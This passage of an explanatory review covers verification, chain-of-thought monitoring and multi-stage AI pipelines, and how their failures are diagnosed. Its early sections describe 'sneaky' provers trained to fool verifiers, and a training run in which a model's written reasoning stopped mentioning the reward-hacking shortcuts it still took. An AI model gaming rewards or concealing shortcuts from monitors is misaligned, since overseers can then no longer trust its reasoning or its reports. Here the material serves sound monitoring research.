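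Rewarding the model only for correct answers made it highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's work, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where human checking is most needed.

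The researchers' remedy was a prover-verifier game, in which the generator is the "prover". Each round has two phases:

1. A small verifier learns to distinguish right from wrong solutions, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

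The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so each verifier learns from mistakes that got past the previous ones. As the rounds went by, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions.

Verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power improved over the rounds, and ones ten times larger were harder to fool. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, which fits the earlier evidence that models judge related models' output leniently. Poor training settings may also explain why the largest verifier didn't become more robust.

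By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. The helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much a person's check is worth, and the experiment covered only easy mathematics with known answers.

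They suggest that a model might avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever form works best and then writing a separate solution for people to check. People could check such a solution fully without learning how the model found the answer. That hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more for advice or long computer tasks, where an overseer may also want to know why the model did what it did.

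### What the written reasoning reveals

In an end-to-end system, the model's written reasoning is often the only record of its intermediate steps. This record can be incomplete if the model does part of the work without writing it down, and misleading if the reasoning it writes is not what produced the answer.

Recent models can do much more than earlier ones without writing out any steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this with mathematics problems. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. In the institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible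 to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect. They show what a model could leave out of its written reasoning, which may differ from what it leaves out in ordinary use.

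Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more direct measurement, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google looked for shortcuts in an existing small run that had put training pressure on the reasoning itself. A shortcut, also called reward hacking, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

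| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the model's solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts it took, then for every 100 at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number its reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen far fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer. Google also did a comparable run in which the training process couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

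The same figures also support reading the model's reasoning, because even at the end of the run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Mention of a shortcut is therefore strong evidence that something went wrong, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that the work was sound.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a language model could catch shortcuts in coding tasks by OpenAI's o3-mini far more effectively when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only its actions and outputs. This was true even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. Reading the reasoning is also useful because when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, it has to do some of the work in the text. The rise from 6 minutes to 40 weakens this argument for short problems, but models now also take on tasks that last hours.

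Korbak and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper. Marcus (2026) endorsed the paper in *Red Alert*, where he was responding to a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. If developers adopt such techniques, overseers lose a record that they can't easily replace by looking at answers.

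There may be fewer shortcuts to catch in newer models' work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, this finding is more reassuring if the testers looked for cheating in the work itself and not only in the reasoning.

Developers can add a good monitor to the training reward to discourage shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure is light. But Google's run suggests that training on the reasoning can make it much less useful as evidence. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning useful as evidence can reward or penalize the answer instead, and use the reasoning only to investigate.

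## What accuracy and compute are lost between stages

A pipeline can lose accuracy in two ways that a single pass avoids. Each added stage can introduce an error, and each message between stages can leave out information the next stage needs.

### When errors multiply

If a pipeline succeeds only when every stage succeeds, and no later stage repairs an earlier mistake, the success rates multiply:

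P(right answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that a stage succeeds when the stages before it have succeeded. If four stages each succeed 90% of the time, the pipeline is right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. For the pipeline to be right 90% of the time, each stage would need to succeed 97.4% of the time.

Verification can recover some of the accuracy lost between stages. Suppose a pipeline has four stages that each succeed 90% of the time, so 66% of its answers are right. A verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system reruns all four stages once whenever the verifier rejects an answer. On the first run, 62% of answers are right and accepted, 7% are wrong and accepted, and 31% are rejected. The second run gets 66% of the rejected cases right, which raises the pipeline's overall accuracy to 83%. If the system instead uses an equally good check after each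 stage and reruns only the stage that was rejected, each stage's success rate rises to 96.75% and the pipeline's to 88%.

| Design | Right answers | Average calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, no check | 66% | 4 |
| One check at the end | 83% | 6.2 |
| A check after each stage | 88% | 8.5 |

These figures assume that a second attempt is independent of the first. A model that repeats its mistakes would gain less.

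Several models working side by side face the same problem when one component combines their results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates that the combined result fails at most n times as often as one of the n parts, and less often if a central component detects errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that errors were 17.2 times as common as with a single model when the models worked independently, and 4.4 times as common when a coordinator checked their work. Both figures are for errors in the record of the models' steps, so they don't directly show how much more often the final answers were wrong.

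### What the next stage never receives

A stage's success depends on what the previous stage passed on, but multiplying success rates treats each rate as fixed. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) isolates this dependence. Its main pipeline solves a math problem in four calls to the same model. The first call lists the numbers and the question, a later one sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer.

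In the strict version, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. In the re-grounded version, it also receives the original problem. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length stay the same. The "decomposition tax" is the re-grounded version's accuracy minus the strict version's. The table gives results for four models on 200 problems from MATH-500:

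| Model | Previous output only | Original problem shown again | One call | Tax, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 |

In the kennel problem, a first stage that lists only the quantities might output "3 shepherds, 2 bulldogs, 5 kg, 3 kg, 7 days". Every number is correct, but the list doesn't show which dogs eat 5 kg. A later stage that assigns the 5 kg to the bulldogs gets 133 kg instead of 147, although no stage has made an arithmetic error.

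Gemma 3 12B's tax is the largest in the 118 main tests, so it isn't typical. The study covered 21 open-weight models from nine organizations, but one couldn't handle long enough texts for the four-stage pipeline comparison. Among the other 20, the tax on that pipeline was clearly above zero for 17 models on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. Of the 118 tests, 70 remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests, and 54 after a stricter one.

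Re-grounding also makes the input longer, and the added length alone might improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with all but at most one word replaced by blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, yet accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three-quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it, so a stage apparently needs nearly the whole problem to benefit.

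### Where to repair the loss

Much of the tax depends on how one stage's instruction is worded. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues asked one stage to pass on either the numbers and the question, or those plus "every relationship stated between them". They also asked for either a list or prose. Gemma 3 12B's tax on MATH-500 varied widely:

| What the stage must pass on | As prose | As a list |
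|---|---|---|
| Numbers and question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |
| Numbers, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |

Asking for relationships in the list lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the kennel problem, this would mean listing that each shepherd eats 5 kilograms.

If a developer can show the original problem to only one later stage, the best choice is a stage after the point where the message drops information. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline that loses information between its second and third calls. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every later call raised accuracy by 25 points, and showing it to the third call alone raised accuracy by 23.5. Showing it only to the second call lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. For all seven models, showing it to the third call worked better than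 showing it to the second on both sets of problems, and on MATH-500 showing it only to the second was worse than showing it to no later call. This makes sense because the second call still has to write a condensed message, so the details it gets from the problem don't reach the third.

To find which stage needs re-grounding, a developer has to re-ground one stage at a time and compare the results. Bu and colleagues tried to predict the stage with a rule based on the stages' instructions, and recorded their predictions before running the test, but the rule failed. For two models, re-grounding a formatting stage that the rule classed as safe added 14 points.

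Re-grounded pipelines typically used only 17% more tokens than strict ones, but re-grounding doesn't make this kind of pipeline better than a single call. On the four-stage design, the re-grounded version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons and scored 12 points lower on average. Where a single call led the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding typically closed 63% of the gap. Bu and colleagues did not test whether the strict pipeline could have gained as much by using the extra tokens another way.

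The largest model had 24 billion parameters, and both main problem sets were mathematical. On a simple non-mathematical task, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons. The strict version is also harsher than many real pipelines because it withholds every earlier output except the last. The 40.5-point loss therefore shows how large the loss from an interface can be, but it isn't an estimate for pipelines in general.

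### Why a verifier need not pay this cost

The stages in these experiments split the work of solving one problem. In a generate-then-verify pipeline, by contrast, the generator can read the whole question and write a complete answer, and the verifier can read both, so neither has to work from a summary. The verifier can still reject a right answer, but not because an earlier stage left out part of the question.

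A verifier loses accuracy if it receives only a fragment. The claim checker that compared "Saturn's total is 82" with a current list went wrong because the splitter had dropped the date. Bu and colleagues note that DnDScore, a 2025 method, checks each claim together with the text it came from, which amounts to re-grounding. A system can still hide the draft to make a check more independent, since it can withhold the earlier answer and show the verifier the question.

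Access to the question may also explain part of a verifier's apparent skill. Bu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an inspector model reviewed other models' messages and recovered up to 96.4% of the errors researchers planted. The inspector always received the conversation history, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the additional review and how much from the fuller context.

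### A benefit of keeping stages apart

Withholding context can also be useful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for an early Claude model to answer multiple-choice questions. The model could reason step by step in one call, write and answer subquestions in one call, or answer each subquestion in a separate call. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the subquestions would ask when each band formed. In the separate calls, the model saw neither the original question nor the options.

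One test of faithfulness was to plant a mistake in the model's written reasoning. If the model relies on that reasoning, the mistake should often change its answer. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
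|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, one call | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions, one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions, separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning by these measures, but their accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Both effects plausibly occur because leaving the user's message out of a call removes useful context along with any hint that could bias the answer. Including the original question in every call would presumably bring the hint back too.

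The experiment used one model and 1,200 questions from four sets. Bu and colleagues later tested the accuracy result on newer models, changing only one thing at a time. They again found that a single call is usually more accurate, but they didn't measure faithfulness.

### Equal budgets

A pipeline that beats a single model may simply have done more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes before its answer. They begin with a theoretical argument. Let C be everything a single model has in its input and M a message written from C. Then

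lowest possible error using M ≥ lowest possible error using C

because anyone who has C could write M from it and then do whatever the reader of M would do. The inequality describes ideal readers. A real model may use a clear summary better than a long and confusing input.

The experiments used four models and two sets of questions that require several steps. In the chain, a planner splits the question into steps, other calls work through them in order, and a last call combines the results. In the debate, two models answer and criticize each other before a final call decides. These are the average accuracies:

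| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Chain of stages | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, none of the designs could reason usefully. At higher limits the single model did better than the chain, and debate nearly matched the single model at 10,000. Models did not have to use the full limit. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 visible tokens per question alone and 530 as a chain, and the chain still did worse. On the harder set, only the single model was right in 124 cases. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final output.

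When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input's tokens with random ones, the chain clearly beat the single model, perhaps because the chain's stages filtered out some of the noise. The single model did better when they replaced 30%, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what a search engine returns.

### Pipelines against strong and weak single models

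*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six published designs that use several agents. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running code. All seven systems used GPT-4.1, and each ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
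| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it works, beat the single agent overall. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse overall. In 371 grade-school math problems from one run, it changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones. On a test of following instructions, however, ChatEval scored 85%, against 63% for the single agent. Jarvis, which plans a task before carrying it out, did best on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools. In a single run of 165 tasks, it completed 47% with 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which completed 38%.

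Kim and colleagues also found that results depended on the task when they compared 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark with equal compute. The effect of using several agents instead of one ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts, to a 70% decline on a planning game, where each step depended on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. This is only a tendency, because their statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance, and EvoAgent improved on a single agent that was already right 77% of the time.

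Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a pipeline closer to generate-then-verify. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem with that proposal in view, and a critic reviews the result. Every stage sees the original question. The table compares each model working alone with a pipeline that uses it in all three roles:

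| Questions | GPT-4o: alone → pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4: alone → pipeline | Gemini 2.5 Pro: alone → pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized exams | 43.7% → 77.2% | 58.2% → 89.7% | 92.4% → 93.5% |
| Programming | 69.3% → 89.0% | 53.5% → 97.6% | 99.2% → 99.2% |
| Logic | 67.5% → 71.4% | 79.5% → 79.5% | 84.5% → 85.2% |

Barrak's figures for the planner suggest that the large gains for Claude and GPT-4o are not strong evidence for pipelines. The planner receives only the question, as a model working alone does, yet Claude as planner was already right on 96% of the programming questions and GPT-4o on 89%. Most of the improvement on those questions therefore came before any later stage acted, perhaps from different instructions or from the way the software read the answers. Later stages seem to have helped more with GPT-4o's exam answers, since its planner was right only 60% of the time.

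### Writing citations in one stage or two

Two studies of cited answers reach opposite conclusions. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models*, trained four small models to answer from a given set of documents. In the direct design, one model writes the text and citations together. In the decomposed design, one model writes the text and a separately trained one adds citations. In the joint design, one model learns both steps and performs them in a single run, first writing the text and then repeating it with citations. These scores, out of 100, measure how well the cited documents support the text:

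| Model | Direct | Decomposed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 41.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 72.0 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 43.3 | 37.0 | 41.6 |

The content was about equally good in all three designs. Cao and Wang explain that the first model in the decomposed design gets no indication that its text will need citations, so it writes sentences that are hard to support. They also tried generating four answers and returning the one that a trained scorer ranked highest. This helped every design, but the gain was so small for the best models that Cao and Wang doubt it justifies the extra compute.

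Saxena and colleagues favor adding citations after the text is written. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers from methods that add citations later and in 69% from methods that write them along with the text. On one set of questions, the most advanced later-citation method included 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its one-pass counterpart. That method searches again and verifies citations after drafting, whereas Cao and Wang's second model only chooses among documents it already has. A second stage is more likely to be worth adding if it brings in new evidence. On short factual claims, one-pass citation had 94% correctness, against 75% for later citation, but it covered only 27% of the expected sources, against 74%.

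### Cost and waiting time

The number of model calls is a poor predictor of how long a user waits. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that using several agents instead of one increased calls by 70% and doubled the cost per question, from about 1 cent to 2 cents. The wait grew by only 31%, from 14.7 to 19.2 seconds, because some agents ran at the same time.

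Stages that depend on each other have to run in sequence. Barrak says the planner–executor–critic pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model systems and were about eight to ten times slower. That slowdown is relative to fast models. Heavier pipelines took 20 to 25 seconds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone took 11 to 15 and was about as accurate as the best pipelines.

A staged system can also be faster. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a group of agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model answered in 7.9 seconds on average, while the same model alone took 21.8. The single agent reprocessed its entire history after every search or other tool call, whereas the agents in the group received short, separate instructions. Shorter inputs save time by leaving out some of that history, but the omissions can also reduce accuracy.

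### The argument from general learning

Some researchers expect hand-designed stages to become unnecessary as models improve. Stages reflect what engineers believe about how to solve a problem, and a sufficiently capable model trained on enough examples may find a better way. Question answering offers some support for this view, since neural networks that could read a passage replaced most of Watson's hand-built scorers.

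Recent measurements also support this view. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing from Barrak's pipelines. Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini versions without a token limit and found that better models improved both the single call and the chain, and that the single call usually did slightly better. Newer models can also do in one pass some work that once seemed to need its own stage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini backed 34% of its clinical claims with a quotation that matched the source word for word, while GPT-5.4 did so for 98%.

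Checking is still necessary despite that last result, which itself took a word-for-word check to establish. Better models also still lose accuracy between stages. In Bu and colleagues' study, three of the newest models lost an average of 23 points on MATH-500 when they couldn't see the original problem, compared with 34 for three older ones.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should keep separate components even if models continue to improve. Company data is private and changes often, and auditors may need to see which rule or record produced a decision. Their proposed system uses small language models to turn emails, tickets and other text into structured data. Databases and ordinary programs then look up the facts and apply the rules. If the system fails, an engineer can test the extraction, the database and the rules separately.

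They give a formula for the number of requests at which the higher cost of building such a system pays off:

N* = extra building cost / (running cost saved per request + failure cost saved per request)

Suppose a modular system costs $50,000 more to build than a single model, but saves 1 cent of computing per request and prevents one failure in every 100 requests. If each failure costs $4, the system saves 5 cents per request in total and pays for itself after a million requests. A company with 10,000 requests should use a single model. The building cost can be very large; Watson, for example, took three years to develop. Singh and colleagues also recommend single models for open-ended work such as drafting policies.

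Their evidence is mostly theoretical. They prove that a system with a database can beat a small model without access to it, but this doesn't settle the comparison with a large model that can search the same database. For that comparison, they offer an argument about cost and control rather than an experiment. Their proof also bounds the modular system's error rate by how often the extraction step fails. That step is an interface between stages, and Bu and colleagues' results show how much a model can lose there when it reduces a text to a list.

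Training the parts together is a possible compromise, because the first part can learn what the next one needs. Cao and Wang's joint design comes closest to this among the systems compared here, although it uses one model for both steps. It recovered about three-quarters of the citation quality that the separately trained models lost for Llama 3.1 8B, but less than a sixth for Mistral Nemo and Qwen. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a more successful example, since the same model learned to write proofs and find their flaws, and it got its best results by using these abilities in separate stages.

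Joint training makes components less independent and therefore harder to govern. If two components have adapted to each other, a company that replaces one may have to retrain or at least retest the other.

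## Finding and repairing the stage that failed

Singh and colleagues argue for separate components partly because, when an answer is wrong, an engineer should be able to find the part that failed and fix it there. However, an engineer can find the part that failed and still not manage to fix it.

### Replacing one stage's output

The basic method for finding the faulty stage is to correct one output and see what changes:

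1. Run the pipeline and save each stage's output.
2. Replace one stage's output with a correct one, written by a person or a stronger model.
3. Rerun the later stages.
4. Compare the new result with the original.

Over many questions, the rise in accuracy estimates how much that stage's errors cost.

The estimate becomes ambiguous when two stages are at fault. Suppose a pipeline has a search stage and a model that reads the documents and answers. A user asks how many moons Saturn has, and the search returns the EarthSky article from March 2025, which gives 274. The model misreads it and answers 128, the number of new moons in the headline. If the engineer supplies the current list, the model makes the same kind of mistake and reports the number of moons most recently added. If the engineer corrects only the reading, the answer becomes 274, which is out of date. The pipeline gives the current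 count, 293, only when the engineer corrects both stages.

Suppose the pipeline gets 30 out of 100 questions right. It gets 20 wrong because of the search alone, 10 because of the reading alone and 40 because of both.

| What the engineer corrects | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Search only | 50 |
| Reading only | 40 |
| Both | 100 |

If an engineer corrects the search first, the system gains 20 right answers, and correcting the reading then adds 50, so the reading looks like the bigger problem. In the opposite order, correcting the reading adds 10 and correcting the search adds 60. Averaging the two orders gives 40 for the search and 30 for the reading, which splits the 40 failures that need both corrections equally between them. Testing each correction only on its own shows gains of 20 and 10 but does not reveal the further 40 from making both.

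"Correct" reading here means giving the best answer that the supplied documents allow. If it meant giving the right answer to the user's question, correcting the last stage would fix every failure, and the test would always identify that stage as the cause.

### When the faulty stage is a bad place to repair

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, applied this method to a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent has four stages, each a call to a language model. A query rewriter restates the customer's request, a planner identifies what the customer wants, a router chooses a tool such as "cancel order", and a response writer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the correct outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the severity of each stage's errors from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers combined the ratings into a failure index:

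F = −Σ log(1 − severity)

F is a sum over the four stages, and a higher F is worse. A stage's contribution is how much F falls when its output is replaced with a correct one. On 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the router contributed most, at 1.018, followed by the planner at 0.817, the response writer at 0.589 and the query rewriter at 0.357. The router also contributed most with two other models and on a set of airline tasks. Correcting a stage removes both its own errors and any errors it causes in later stages, so its contribution includes more than the damage to the final reply.

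Yoon and Kim then tried to repair the agent by adding five examples of a stage's worst mistakes to its prompt, each with the correct output. They tested this on new tasks. The table gives the change in F, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Model | Examples added to rewriter | Examples added to router | Router outputs replaced with correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.191 | +0.243 | −2.007 |
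| Qwen3-32B | −0.659 | +0.683 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.402 | −0.013 | −1.795 |

For every model, adding the examples to the router worked less well than adding them to the rewriter, and it made two of the three agents worse than before. Correct router outputs helped greatly, so the diagnosis was sound, but the examples didn't produce those outputs. For GPT-4o mini, rewriting the router's instructions or switching the router to a stronger model made almost no difference either.

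The benefit of patching the rewriter is less certain than the table suggests. For GPT-4o mini, the difference between patching the rewriter and patching the router was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.008), but the improvement from patching the rewriter alone was not (p = 0.086). That improvement wasn't significant for the other two models either.

Yoon and Kim propose that later stages adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones. For example, the router often passes on a product's name when the tool needs a catalog number. If the response writer works well with names, correcting the router to pass numbers could make the replies worse.

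As evidence, Yoon and Kim estimate adaptation from the share of tasks that went better when the router worked from corrected inputs than when it kept its old output. This share was 98.2% for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen, the two agents that the router examples harmed, and 0% for Llama. But the share measures how the router responds to the stages before it, while the explanation concerns how the response writer responds to the router. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern, and Yoon and Kim acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

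Two other results fit the explanation poorly. If the response writer depended on the router's errors, fully correct router outputs should have disrupted it too, but they brought the largest gains. The accuracy of the router's first tool choice also fell after the examples were added, from 37.8% to 33.3% for GPT-4o mini and from 44.9% to 24.5% for Qwen. The response writer runs after that choice, so it can't have caused the drop. A simpler explanation is that five extreme examples misled the router, especially since Qwen's examples came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Whatever the cause, an engineer has to test a repair on the whole pipeline, as IBM did with changes to Watson.

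### Finding the faulty step in a record

Producing correct outputs for every stage takes a lot of work, so researchers have also tried asking a language model to find the faulty step in the record of a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, assuming that the later steps then go right. This definition settles the problem of order by convention. In the search-and-reading example, all 40 shared failures are attributed to the search because it comes first.

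Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It was better at finding the exact step when it inspected one step at a time, but was still right only 14.2% of the time.

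Other researchers classify failures by kind. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and verification. People applying the categories agreed closely (kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The full dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven agent frameworks. Developers can use the categories to see which problems recur, but a recurring problem may not be what made a run fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that the taxonomy's verification failures also appear frequently in successful runs.

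Records of coding work are especially hard to read because they are long and full of program output. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, tested their system on 102 failed coding runs, which averaged 52 steps. TrajAudit first reads the failed software test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. It then hides most tool output, except code changes and text containing words such as "error", and lets a language model open the hidden parts as needed. All the methods below used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

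| Method | Exact step found | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting one step at a time | 22.6% | 44.1% |
| Reading the whole record at once | 24.5% | 52.0% |
| TRAIL, which lists all errors first | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| FAMAS, which compares repeated runs | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 65.7% |

The labels in this test are unusually well supported. For 30 of the runs, the annotators corrected the labeled step and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. But the researchers started with 500 runs and excluded those with unclear tasks or more than one failing test. Failures with several causes are common in practice and probably harder to trace.

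When TrajAudit was wrong, it chose a step after the actual error 81% of the time. It found only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run. If an agent misunderstands the request at the start, for example, every later step may follow sensibly from that misunderstanding. TrajAudit tends to point to the code change where the problem becomes visible, and an engineer who corrected only that change would leave the original misunderstanding in place.

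### Following an error from step to step

A newer method, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tries to trace visible errors back to their source. It has a language model map which earlier outputs each step used. In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieved a correct table, step 16 left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists, and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. DeFA followed the links back from the wrong count and correctly identified step 16 as the source.

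In Zhang and colleagues' set of failures, DeFA found the exact failed step in 52.7% of cases, compared with 27.2% when the same model, GLM-5.2, inspected one step at a time. Removing the links that show how errors spread lowered DeFA's accuracy to 40.2%. On the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

DeFA scored 80.3% on 300 text records from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but this is weaker evidence. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made each failure by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept only the errors that made the run fail. The labels are therefore reliable, but the inserted errors can be easy to recognize. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at the reasoning in each step separately, and it found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps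 in the two agent systems that record reasoning. GPT-4.1 found only 59% in one of those systems, so models without special training may not use such clues. Still, a high score on inserted errors doesn't show how well a method finds natural ones. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether better diagnoses lead to better repairs. They used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the written instructions for an agent that edits spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agent's accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when another method's original failure analysis guided the revisions. Unlike Yoon and Kim's router examples, these diagnoses helped improve later work.

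### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning

A diagnosis based only on a record remains a guess. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of Zhang and colleagues' cases and found that 14 had uncertain labels. In one case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both were at fault. Some runs also contained several attempts with different plans, each with its own decisive error. In such cases, it makes little sense to look for a single faulty step, because any of several changes may repair the run.

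DoVer tests a diagnosis by editing the suspected instruction or plan and rerunning from that point three times. In one case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, so telling it to do so didn't help, which refuted the diagnosis. DoVer's edits repaired 18% to 28% of failed attempts on research tasks and 49% on math problems.

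On the research tasks, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't carry out the edited instruction. For example, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. The inconclusive tests helped the researchers find out what the agent lacked. After they added the missing tool and fixed the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of these cases.

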